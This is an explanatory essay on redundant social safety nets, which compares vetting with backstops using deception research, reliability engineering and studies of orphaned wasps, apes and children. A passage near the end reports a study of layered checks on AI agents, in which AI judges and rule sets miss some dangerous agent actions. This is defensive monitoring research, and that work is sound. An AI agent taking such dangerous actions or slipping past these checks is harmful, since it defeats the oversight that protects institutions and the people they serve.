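# Redundant social safety nets as protection against misplaced trust

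## Why is careful vetting not enough?

People depend on one another for necessities such as food, money, care in illness and help raising children. A social safety net, broadly defined, is whatever keeps a person from ruin when someone they depend on dies, falls ill, lets them down or turns against them. It can be a welfare state or an insurance policy, and in many societies it is mainly kin and neighbors. The net is redundant when a person who loses one helper still has others.

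*James Reason*, a memoir for the British Academy by Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026), recounts how the British psychologist lost both parents in childhood. Born James Tootle in 1938, he lost his father in the Blitz and his mother several years later. His maternal grandfather, Thomas Reason, brought him up, and the boy took his surname. These losses did not result from trusting the wrong people, and no study of the parents' characters would have revealed that both would die early. The boy still had someone to raise him because a third adult was alive and willing to do it.

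Vetting means judging whether a person or system can be trusted before relying on them, as when a parent interviews a babysitter or a bank checks an applicant's references. A backstop is a person, rule or reserve that limits the harm after the trusted party has failed. Thomas Reason was a backstop, and so is a cap on what a single clerk can pay out. Redundancy means having more than one way to get a necessary thing done, so that one failure does not prevent it. Some backstops also provide redundancy, but savings set aside against theft do not, because they cannot do the job the thief was trusted to do. Defense in depth means having several safeguards of different kinds, one behind another, each able to stop what the others miss.

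Anthropologists have closely studied two old arrangements of this sort, one for sharing care and one for sharing risk. An alloparent is anyone other than a parent who helps care for a child or young animal. An allomother is anyone other than the mother who does so, including the father. In cooperative breeding, alloparents regularly help care for the young, though biologists dispute how strictly to define the term. In *Mothers and Others*, published in *Natural History*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy describes the Efe, foragers of central Africa, whose babies have an average of fourteen caretakers, most of them close kin. By eighteen weeks, an Efe baby spends more time with allomothers than with its mother. In risk pooling, people spared by a misfortune help those it hits, as when a herder whose animals survived gives some to a neighbor whose animals died.

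Most of the anthropological evidence concerns death, illness and shortage, and much less concerns betrayal. Institutions now face a related problem with AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little step-by-step direction, for example by sending payments or changing records. No established literature connects the two subjects, so applying a lesson from one to the other is an inference that needs its own argument.

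### How well people judge whom to trust

If people could tell in advance who would let them down, they would need backstops only against death, illness and honest accident. The largest body of evidence on this concerns lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished documents, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, usually half of them lies, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. The judges did not know the speakers and had no special training or lie detector.

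In the studies Bond and DePaulo analyzed, people trying to tell lies from truths were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing what they heard. The result was fairly stable across studies. After Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance variation from small samples, the standard deviation of average accuracy between studies was only about 4.5 percentage points.

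Bond and DePaulo found that people have some ability to tell truths from lies. It came to about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects that social psychologists study but offers little reassurance to someone choosing a treasurer. A stronger objection to relying on these experiments is that they only loosely resemble ordinary life. Only about 12% of the groups of judges had any special incentive to get the answer right, and people deciding whom to rely on usually have longer than a minute.

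People vetting someone also want to know what that person will do. Researchers test this kind of prediction with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both receive $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, that player receives $3 and the other gets nothing. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three experiments in which students talked face to face, knowing that the game would follow, then played it and guessed one another's choices. The paper combines the results with those of three earlier experiments. The conversations lasted 10 to 30 minutes, and students who planned to defect had a strong incentive to seem cooperative, so the set-up is a passable model of a job interview.

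The odds that a guesser predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner was a cooperator as when the partner was a defector (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). At that ratio, a guesser who expected cooperation from 60% of the defectors would expect it from about 77% of the cooperators. The skill is real, but Sparks and colleagues call it "far from perfect". The guessers expected cooperation too often. One of the three new experiments found no skill, and the six results differed by more than chance would explain.

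People are worse at predicting who will cooperate when they have less information. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), students chatted in threes for ten minutes without being told that a game would follow, and afterwards they could not pick out the defectors. In *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano, 2024), 300 people saw only photographs of earlier players and were right 50.8% of the time, statistically no better than guessing. *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) reports that people who watched a televised version of the dilemma rated cooperators only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors.

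Knowing how people have behaved helps predict what they will do. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, asked 422 people to predict the choices of 94 players over two rounds. Their guesses became more accurate in every condition once they saw what each player and partner had done in the first round, while a short video was no more useful than a photograph. But the share of players who cooperated fell from 74.5% in the first round to 53.2% in the second. A person's reliability can depend on what happens to them after vetting, which an initial check cannot cover.

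### What screening leaves behind

Real vetting can draw on references, trial periods and background checks, so it may be much more accurate than a stranger's guess. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 5% are unreliable, and screening rejects 80% of the unreliable candidates and 10% of the rest. The numbers are invented, but they assume more accurate judgments than people made in the experiments.

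There are 50 unreliable candidates, of whom 40 fail the screening and 10 pass. Of the 950 reliable ones, 95 fail and 855 pass. So 865 people get through, and 10 of them are unreliable, which is about 1.2%. An institution that relies on 100 of these people, each of whom may fail independently of the others, has this chance of having at least one unreliable person among them:

1 − (1 − 10/865)^100 ≈ 0.69

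The screening was worth doing because it cut the expected number of unreliable people among the hundred from five to about 1.2, and the chance of at least one from above 99% to 69%. But that still leaves at least one more likely than not. The calculation also assumes that unreliable people get through independently. If one blind spot in the screening tended to let them in together, the chance of having any would be lower, but the chance of having several at once could be higher. AI agents may be even less independent, and they are also hard to test in ways that people are not.

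An institution could screen harder, but to bring the 69% down to 10% without rejecting any more reliable people, it would have to catch about 98% of the unreliable candidates instead of 80%. A stricter test usually rejects more reliable people as well, and in the original example 95 of the 135 rejected candidates were already reliable. Governments have met this problem with the polygraph. Its accuracy is well above chance when investigators ask about a specific known event, but the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) advised the US government against relying on it to screen employees for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that officials who use such a test might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve the odds of catching one threat.

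As a rough comparison, suppose 5% of candidates were unreliable and screeners were no better at spotting them than Bond and DePaulo's judges were at spotting lies. The screeners would reject 47% of the unreliable candidates and 39% of the reliable ones. Among those who passed, 4.4% would still be unreliable, and a group of a hundred would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. Lying and unreliability are different, so this shows only how little a weak test can do when unreliable people are rare.

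### Different failures need different backstops

A babysitter can fail a family by omission, such as never turning up, or by a harmful act, such as hurting the child. A substitute who arrives in time can make up for an omission but cannot undo an injury. For harmful acts, a backstop has to limit what one person can do alone, put someone nearby who will notice and can intervene, or pay for the repair afterwards. Adding helpers may even raise the risk of harm, because every helper has access to the child or, in an office, to the bank account.

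Both omissions and harmful acts can be either misfortunes or betrayals. Death, illness and honest mistakes are misfortunes, whereas betrayal is a choice to abandon or exploit someone who trusted the betrayer. A father who dies and a father who walks out both leave a household without his help, and Hrdy, in Natural History, mentions both when she writes that fathers "may die or defect". A nurse who misreads a label and a nurse who poisons a patient both do harm by acting.

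Whether a father fails to provide supper through misfortune or betrayal makes little difference to the child, but it matters a good deal to whoever designs the backstop. Misfortune tends to be visible, so other people can respond to it, while a betrayer has reason to hide what is happening and can choose a moment when nobody is looking. A betrayer may also disable the backstop. A grandfather is little help to a child if the father has cut him off from the family, and a reserve fund is little help if the dishonest treasurer controls it. Vetting is better suited to catching betrayers, because a dishonest person may have left evidence of past dishonesty, but it has almost no hope of foreseeing a misfortune such as an air raid.

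James Reason spent much of his career studying how organizations guard against failure, and the best-known picture of layered safeguards is his. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each safeguard in a hazardous system, such as an alarm, a surgeon or a written procedure, to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are its weaknesses, and they keep opening, closing and moving. The next slice normally stops a hazard that gets through one hole, so an accident usually happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the danger. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an untrustworthy alarm, which result from decisions by designers and managers and may lie dormant for years. After an accident, Reason thought it more important to learn how and why the defenses had failed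 than who had blundered. Pidgeon and colleagues add the working rule that people should never let a situation decay until a single barrier is their only protection.

The Swiss cheese model suits accidents better than betrayal. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the metaphor directs attention to randomness, "as opposed to deliberate action". A thief looks for holes in the defences, and an insider can make new ones. In Reason's account of Chernobyl, the operators switched off successive safety systems in violation of plant procedures. They were not saboteurs, but a saboteur with the same access could have done the same. Even without malice, the holes may not be independent. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality, warns that in medicine they line up more often than they would if they were independent.

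### Dividing money between vetting and backstops

James Reason divided error management into two parts, making dangerous errors rarer and building systems that tolerate the remaining errors and contain the damage. He complained that managers who think mainly about individuals spend most of their resources on making people less fallible. He was referring to discipline, retraining and poster campaigns rather than vetting, but the same division applies, because vetting makes failures rarer and backstops reduce the harm from those that still happen.

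Vetting and backstops can complement each other, especially when a backstop has limited capacity. Suppose the institution with 100 people keeps a reserve big enough to cover one failure, and every unreliable person fails. The reserve would be enough about 4% of the time without screening, and about 68% of the time with the screening in the example. Similarly, a grandfather who can take in one orphan is an adequate backstop only while orphans are few. Backstops also often consist of people, who need vetting too.

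Vetting and backstops can also compete for the same money. When the reserve is not the bottleneck, the expected loss is roughly the number of failures multiplied by the damage each one does. Cutting either figure by a tenth then saves the same amount, so the next dollar should go to whichever cut costs less. Spending on one also lowers the return on the other. If a payment cap halves what a dishonest clerk can take, another round of background checks saves half as much as it would have without the cap.

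## How much does each extra backstop add?

An institution can estimate what it stands to lose by relying on someone as a product of three numbers:

expected loss = (chance of relying on an unreliable agent who then fails) × (chance that every backstop then fails) × (size of the loss)

An agent here is anyone, human or AI, who acts on the institution's behalf, and the expected loss is an average over many cases of trusting an agent. Vetting reduces the chance that an agent fails, an auditor reduces the chance that a failure isn't caught in time, and a cap on payments reduces the size of the loss.

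In the invented screening example, about 1.2% of the people who passed were unreliable. Suppose each of them eventually fails, an uncaught failure costs $500,000, and the institution's only auditor misses 10% of failures. The expected loss is 0.012 × 0.1 × $500,000, or $600 for each person the institution relies on.

Now suppose the institution can afford one improvement. More screening would halve the share of unreliable people and save $300 per person. A second auditor who missed only 10% of what the first had missed would save $540, so the auditor would be the better choice. But a second auditor who missed 83% of what the first had missed would save only about $100, so screening would be better. The choice depends on how often the second backstop fails when the first has failed, which is much harder to find out than how often it fails in general.

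### Why vetting gets expensive

Software engineers face a similar choice. They can test a program and fix its faults before use, which is their nearest equivalent to vetting. Or they can add the equivalent of a second backstop through design diversity, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job so that one may work when another fails. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the theory and the evidence.

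Software testing has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and colleagues cite data on large IBM systems where a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of those faults hardly changes how often a system fails. Early background checks may likewise catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, though this is an inference from software to people.

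Proving that something is reliable takes a lot of testing. To be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, a tester must see about 4,600 uses without a failure, because a system that failed once in 1,000 would get through that many only about 1% of the time. For one failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 46,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, but few employers could watch an applicant handle 46,000 payments. The trials must also resemble real use, and a dishonest applicant has reason to behave honestly while someone is watching.

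If two redundant systems each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. Showing that rate directly would take about 4.6 million trials. Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming the one-in-a-million figure, because the failures of separately written programs are generally not independent.

A second program can still be good value. In one experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe, a second program took over when a check found an error in the first, and the pair avoided about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone. Two programs may cost about twice as much as one, but making a single program that much better could cost even more. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat the choice between two ordinary programs and one better program as a question of cost in each case.

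### Independence and shared causes

Suppose three backstops each miss 10% of failures, whether or not the others miss them. Of every 1,000 failures, the first backstop catches 900, the second catches 90 of the remaining 100, and the third catches 9 of the last 10. One gets through, so the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Even in this case, each backstop catches only a tenth as many failures as the one before.

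But backstops may share a weakness. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives the example of two pressure sensors connected to the same pipe fitting. If solids block the fitting, neither sensor can detect high pressure. Engineers look for whatever the safeguards have in common, such as the same design, staff, procedures or location. A grandfather and an aunt are two backstops for a child, but one bomb can kill both if they live in the same house.

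The most widely used way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a safeguard's failures into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from causes that disable all the safeguards at once, and the rest are independent. If there are n backstops and each misses a fraction q of failures, then approximately:

joint miss rate = βq + [(1 − β)q]^n

With three backstops, a miss rate of 10% and a β of 10%, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The independent part is 0.09 cubed, or about 0.07%. The joint miss rate is therefore about 1.1%, roughly ten times what it would be if the backstops failed independently. A fourth backstop would lower it only to about 1.0%, and no number of further backstops could bring it below 1%. Halving β to 5% while keeping three backstops would lower it to about 0.6%. An institution in this position would gain far more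 from reducing the weaknesses its backstops share than from adding another backstop with the same weaknesses.

Even a β of 1% would roughly double the joint miss rate of the three backstops, from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the chance of all three missing independently is so small. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values of β from 0.5% to 5% for devices that process signals and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves. They also list criticisms of the checklist, including that some questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. The figures are for industrial equipment, so they are no guide to β for a treasurer and an auditor who trained together.

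The model is also crude because, in it, a shared cause always defeats every safeguard, while in practice it might defeat two out of three. Using the model also requires someone to identify or guess at the shared causes. Safeguards can fail together even when they have no designer, supplier or location in common, because some failures are hard for anyone to catch.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

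Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out for programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a given job, and defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of those programs that would get it wrong. They modeled developing two programs separately as drawing two at random from this population.

The same reasoning works for safeguards. If a case has difficulty θ (theta), two separately developed safeguards both miss it with probability θ × θ. Nothing connects them once the case is known. But the cases differ, so the joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all the cases, and that average always equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

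joint miss rate of two safeguards = (mean difficulty)² + (variance of difficulty)

The first term is the chance that both safeguards fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, and it is never negative. So the two safeguards are independent only if every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins, each with a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

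The effect can be much larger. Suppose that each safeguard misses 1% of the cases in an easy group, which makes up 90% of the total, and 91% of the cases in a hard group, which makes up the other 10%. It misses 10% of cases on average. Two safeguards together miss:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083

Two safeguards together miss 8.3% of cases, compared with 1% if they failed independently. The squared mean contributes 1 percentage point and the variance the other 7.3. Adding a third safeguard lowers the rate only to 7.5%. A case that one safeguard has missed is probably a hard one, so the next safeguard has an 83% chance of missing it too. For this reason, the second auditor in the first example could be worth only $100, even if both auditors were honest, equally good and had never met.

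| Number of backstops, each missing 10% | Independent | 10% of misses have a shared cause | A tenth of cases are hard for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

In the last column, more safeguards do keep helping, but it would take 25 of them to bring the joint miss rate below 1%.

These figures come from an invented example. Real ones are hard to get, because measuring the difficulty of a case would require trying many separately developed safeguards on it. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the model cannot predict how reliable a particular pair will be, and that anyone who wants to know must measure the pair itself. There is good evidence, at least in software, that separately developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. John Knight and Nancy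 Leveson found this in programs that people wrote in the 1980s, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 coincident failures among AI-written programs, where independence predicted about 115.

The same problem can arise between vetting and a backstop. If the screener and the auditor both rely on paperwork, a good forger may get past both. The auditor's miss rate in the expected-loss formula should therefore be the rate among people who passed the screening, since they are disproportionately the hard cases. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar problem with programs that back each other up, where testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

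The examples so far assume that any one backstop can stop a failure by itself. Results can be worse if a majority must agree before anyone acts. In the example with the hard group, one safeguard misses 10% of cases, three voting by majority miss 9.8%, and five miss 9.9%. Going from three voters to five does slight harm because most voters are wrong on hard cases, and a bigger vote makes the wrong result more certain. Eckhardt and Lee found that, for this reason, there can be a best number of voters, which was seven in one of their hypothetical cases.

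### Using different methods

Two auditors who read the same ledger in the same way will tend to find the same frauds hard. One who reads the ledger and another who telephones the suppliers may not. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover safeguards that their designers deliberately develop by different methods. Each method, A or B, has its own pattern of difficulty:

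joint miss rate = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two different safeguards can fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose B has the same miss rates as A in the last example, but a different tenth of the cases is hard for it. Each misses 10% of cases on its own, but together they miss only 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. If half of the cases that are hard for A are also hard for B, together they miss 4.2%. They miss 1% together only when a tenth of the cases that are hard for A are also hard for B, which is the overlap expected by chance.

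Combining safeguards that use different methods may be especially useful against betrayal. Like the Swiss cheese model, the calculations so far suit accidents better than theft, because a thief can choose a hard case every time. If two safeguards both used method A, a thief who always chose cases hard for A would get past them 83% of the time. If one of them used the other method instead, the same thief would get past both only 0.9% of the time. This is an inference from a model of accidents, and it fails if the thief can find even one type of fraud that is hard for both methods.

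Littlewood and colleagues are doubtful about promising better-than-independent results. They found no way to justify assuming the necessary negative covariance in a real project, and thought it might be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They were more confident of the weaker claim that a mixed pair of methods should beat a pair of the same kind if the methods are equally good on average, because two methods will almost always differ somewhat in what they find hard. Littlewood and Miller also found that where any one of several safeguards is enough, spreading the available methods evenly is best. An institution with five safeguards and three methods should use AABBC rather than AAABC, other things being equal. They found no similarly simple rule for systems in which two out of three safeguards must work.

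Safeguards often differ in quality, and a second copy of a good one can add more protection than a different but poor one. If a safeguard missed 90% of cases, independently of A, the two together would miss 9%, slightly more than the 8.3% missed by two copies of A.

Some recent evidence suggests that a second check on an AI agent adds more when it uses a different method from the first. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on agents' actions. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions missed 5.2% together, while a set of fixed rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the rate expected if their misses were independent. Yang also found that a safeguard's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra pack of rules cut the rule system's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but when three AI judges were also checking, the same dangerous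 actions got through with or without the extra rules.

### When another layer is not worth having

An extra backstop is worth having if the expected loss it prevents outweighs all its drawbacks. Upkeep and salaries are the obvious drawbacks, but false alarms can be a larger one. As Yang notes, a failure gets through only if every layer misses it, while any one layer can raise a false alarm. Adding layers therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms.

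Suppose an institution makes 10,000 payments, of which 10 are fraudulent. Each fraud that gets through costs $20,000. A check catches 90% of frauds but also stops 2% of honest payments, and each of those mistakes costs $10 in delay and staff time. If the checks make both kinds of error independently, the first saves $180,000 in fraud and causes about 200 false alarms, which cost $2,000. A second check saves another $18,000 for about the same cost in false alarms. A third saves $1,800, but its false alarms cost about $1,920, so it loses money even before the cost of running it is included.

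If some frauds are hard for every check to catch, as in the earlier example, the second check saves only about $3,400, which might not cover an auditor's wages. A fourth check saves more than it would if the checks were independent, about $1,400 instead of $180, because there is more fraud left to catch, but it still costs more than it saves. A second check with a different set of hard cases would save about $19,600, leaving only about $380 of expected fraud for a third check to catch.

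Extra layers can also damage the existing ones. Littlewood and colleagues point out that redundant systems are more complex to design, need more coordination and can fail in new ways. Airbus used separately written software in several airliners, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the software teams apart would have restricted their contact with the system engineers. Boeing considered that contact an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. The payment example also assumes that each checker stays as careful as before, but people may relax when they know someone else is checking.

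The average loss a backstop prevents can understate its worth to an institution that a single large loss would ruin. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which adding a second program only halves the average failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But the developers cannot be sure their own system is average. The failure rate they could promise with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, because the second program protects them if the first turns out to be unusually bad. An institution that could not survive a large loss might sensibly pay for that protection even if it cost more than the average loss it prevented.

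## What happens to the young when a caregiver dies?

A caregiver's death is easier to study than most failures of care because someone usually remembers when it happened. It is also purely a failure by omission. Researchers can compare young that lost a caregiver with young that did not to estimate how much of the lost care others replaced.

### Wasps that finish a nestmate's work

In some wasp species, a female can start a nest as a lone foundress or join one as a helper and rear mostly another female's young. Helping evolved partly because helpers often assist relatives, and partly because a helper's nestmates can finish rearing the young if she dies. A larva may need care for longer than an adult can expect to live, so a lone foundress often dies with her brood half-reared, and the brood usually dies too. Biologists call the helper's advantage assured fitness returns, where fitness means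 success in passing on genes, including through relatives.

Suppose a larva needs 100 days of care and every adult has a 1% chance of dying each day (both numbers are invented). A lone foundress then has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of living long enough to finish raising it. A helper is no more likely to survive, but if she dies, her nestmates can finish raising the larva. Either female works for about 63 of the 100 days on average. If nestmates always take over, all of the helper's days go into young that live, compared with only about 37 of the lone foundress's 63.

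Field, Shreeves and colleagues (2000), in *Insurance-based advantage to helpers in a tropical hover wasp*, tested the idea by removing some helpers from nests. This left the remaining wasps with more brood than a group of their size would normally rear. They raised the larger extra brood to maturity but not the smaller ones, which they may have fed to the larger. The extra work did not raise the adults' death rate or slow the brood's development. New helpers probably joined the reduced groups for a time and did some of the work.

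Shreeves, Cant and colleagues (2003), in *Insurance-based advantages for subordinate co-foundresses in a temperate paper wasp*, found much the same in a second species, even when they removed helpers long before the nest had produced any workers. These groups did not attract extra recruits or forage harder. They probably coped by using their smallest offspring as a food store. The surviving wasps therefore preserved most of the dead helper's investment but lost the brood in which the group had invested least.

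Shreeves and colleagues found that nestmates preserved a helper's work. They also looked for a different advantage, called survivorship insurance, in which larger groups are less likely to fail altogether, but did not detect it.

Because the researchers removed the helpers, poor conditions at a nest cannot have caused both the loss of the helpers and the fate of the brood. *Major benefits of guarding behavior in subsocial bees* (2016) counts only a few such removal experiments among stinging wasps, bees and ants, although biologists often cite the failure of orphaned nests as a major force in the evolution of social life.

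### Orphaned gorillas and chimpanzees

Shreeves and colleagues suggest that vertebrates may lose more young than wasps do when a group member dies, because vertebrates have no food store of this kind. Mountain gorillas may be an exception, at least after the age of two. *Social groups buffer maternal loss in mountain gorillas* (Morrison, Eckardt and colleagues, 2021) used 53 years of records from Rwanda. Of 200 young gorillas that reached the age of two, 59 lost their mothers before the age of eight, because the mother died or moved permanently to another group. Morrison and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in survival between these orphans and the rest. Orphaned females also first gave birth at about the usual age, and their first infants survived about as often as those of other females.

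The study included so few orphans that it could have missed substantial harm. For females that lost their mothers between the ages of two and four, the estimates imply about twice the normal death rate, but the 95% interval runs from about two-thirds of the normal rate to more than six times it. For males of the same age, the estimated death rate is about 30% below normal, and just as uncertain. Morrison and colleagues reply that studies of other species have found significant effects with similar numbers of animals, so any harm to gorillas is probably smaller than in those species.

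Some of the harm may appear later. Among males that lost their mothers between the ages of four and eight, 11 of 13 left their birth group before they were 16, compared with 15 of 40 males that kept their mothers. Models suggest that males that leave have about half as many offspring over their lives.

Morrison and colleagues compared the six months before and after 21 incidents in which young gorillas lost their mothers, to see who took the mothers' place. Before the loss, the young spent 39% of their time within two meters of their mothers. Afterwards, the time they spent that close to other gorillas rose by 42%, which more than made up for the lost time near their mothers. Physical contact with others, such as grooming and resting together, rose by only 28%, leaving the orphans with about a third less contact than before. Ties strengthened most with the group's dominant male, whether or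 not he was the orphan's father, but also with gorillas of a similar age and some older siblings.

The orphaned gorillas mostly strengthened ties they already had, and gained new partners no faster than other young gorillas in the group. The records don't show whether the orphans sought out the others or the others approached them. The timing is consistent with these ties having kept the orphans alive, but the records are not enough to prove it.

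Chimpanzees help orphans too, with less success. Morrison and colleagues cite evidence that male chimpanzees are less likely to survive if they lose their mothers before age 15, and females if they lose theirs before age 10. Both ages are years after weaning. According to *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos* (2024), males that lose their mothers after weaning but before maturity also reproduce later and less successfully. One reason may be that young chimpanzees still depend on their mothers for growth at that age, as *Maternal effects on offspring growth indicate post-weaning juvenile dependence in chimpanzees* (2020) reports from measurements of muscle mass.

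Chimpanzee orphans receive uneven help. *'Adoption' by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees* (2014) followed one community for 21 years, in which 11 young lost their mothers. Six of them belonged to three sets of siblings, and in each set an older sibling aged nine to eleven took over care. An unrelated female adopted a four-year-old with no siblings, but only after 11 months without consistent care. Nobody adopted the other four. Two of those disappeared, a four-year-old survived for less than two years, and a ten-year-old who already traveled with the adult males managed alone.

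Morrison and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from how the two species live. A gorilla group stays together, so an orphan remains beside the same adults and can follow them to food. Chimpanzee communities keep splitting into parties and re-forming, so an orphan cannot count on any particular companion being nearby. Gorillas also have less need for skills such as cracking nuts, which young chimpanzees may learn best when close to their mothers.

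### When a human mother dies

In *Who keeps children alive?*, Sear and Mace (2008) reviewed studies of 45 populations to learn whether children were more likely to survive when particular relatives were alive or present. Most of these populations farmed and had little or no access to modern medicine or contraception. In all 28 populations with evidence on mothers, children were more likely to die if their mothers had died.

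How much a mother's death raised her child's risk of dying depended greatly on the child's age. When a mother died giving birth in nineteenth-century Sweden, only 1.6% of the babies survived. In Bangladesh in the late 1960s, 5% did. Children who lost their mothers during the first year had much better chances in several places. In Burkina Faso, for example, half of them lived to at least age six, and 48% did in a historical German population. Thirteen studies tested whether the effect changed with age, and 11 found that it declined substantially as children got older. In five studies, it disappeared once the child was two.

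Two-year-olds cannot feed or protect themselves, so Sear and Mace infer that other people took over their care. But for most of human history, no other food could safely replace breast milk for a young baby, and another woman could nurse the child only if she was producing milk. A newborn with many willing relatives might therefore still have had no one to nurse it. Even a woman who could nurse usually gained more, in evolutionary terms, by feeding her own children, because breastfeeding takes a lot of energy and delays the next pregnancy.

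The newborn figures may exaggerate this, because a birth that goes badly enough to kill the mother can also injure the baby. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and no number of helpers could fully make up for it. The limits of the safety net can also change. In the same Bangladeshi population, 26% of babies whose mothers died in childbirth survived by the 1980s, about five times the rate in the 1960s.

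Customs affect who may nurse a child. Tanaka, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, compared two groups of African hunter-gatherers, the Baka of Cameroon and the !Xun of Namibia. Among the Baka, they saw infants of one, two and six months nursed by women other than the mother, including an aunt, two grandmothers and a woman who was not a blood relative. They saw none of this among the !Xun, whose customs do not permit it. Tanaka and colleagues counted any suckling, whether or not the baby got milk, so some of the Baka nursing may have been for comfort.

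More recent evidence from the Pimbwe of Tanzania fits the pattern. Minocher, Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross (2024), in *Little evidence that nonmonogamous family structures are detrimental to children's well-being*, analyzed 20 years of records from one village. They estimate that a girl whose mother died in her first year had a 58% chance of living to 19, compared with 79% for a girl whose parents were both alive and married only to each other. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval for the difference of roughly zero to 42 percentage points. Children who survived the loss usually lived with a maternal aunt or grandmother and did about as well as other children in height and schooling.

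Losing a caregiver may harm children in ways that survival, height and schooling don't measure. In their late teens, Pimbwe children without mothers weighed more than others of the same height. For 15-year-old girls, the difference was about 5 kg. Minocher and colleagues suspect that some of the girls were pregnant when weighed. If so, losing a mother may have led some girls to seek support in early marriage.

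### Fathers, grandmothers and other relatives

If children recover from a mother's death because others step in, it should be possible to find out who those others are. Sear and Mace counted the studies in which each relative's presence went with higher or lower child survival:

| Relative | Studies | Higher survival | No clear effect | Lower survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 22 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
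| Maternal grandmother | 13 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Paternal grandmother | 17 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Maternal grandfather | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Paternal grandfather | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Fathers matter less in these figures than many anthropologists had assumed. Among the 15 studies with better statistical controls, eight found no link between a father's death and a child's. This does not mean that fathers did nothing. Ten of the 22 studies covered only children under five, who depend heavily on kinds of care that fathers in most of these societies seldom gave. Fathers may also be easier to replace than mothers. In the Gambian population that Sear and Mace studied themselves, related men and their families shared a compound, and about 40% of widows married a brother of their dead husband. A child there could lose its father and still have men to farm for it and protect it. (In a few societies much of a father's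 value lay in protecting his children from other men.)

Grandmothers, especially maternal ones, helped more often than fathers did. In some populations, a maternal grandmother made the most difference around weaning, when a child is first exposed to germs in food and often has to compete with a new baby. A paternal grandmother tended to matter most in the first month or year, perhaps because she had made the mother's life easier or harder during pregnancy. The effects vary a good deal between societies. *Grandmothers and Children's Schooling in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017) notes that maternal grandmothers seemed to double a child's chances of survival in rural Gambia, but had no positive effect among the Kipsigis of Kenya, who organize their families around the male line.

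Sear and Mace also found that children with siblings old enough to help were more likely to survive in five of six studies. Aunts and uncles had mixed effects, and in historical China, motherless children had higher mortality when aunts were present. In two studies, children with stepmothers were about as likely to survive as children with living mothers. This may be partly because the children with stepmothers were older on average and had already lived through the dangerous period after their mother's death.

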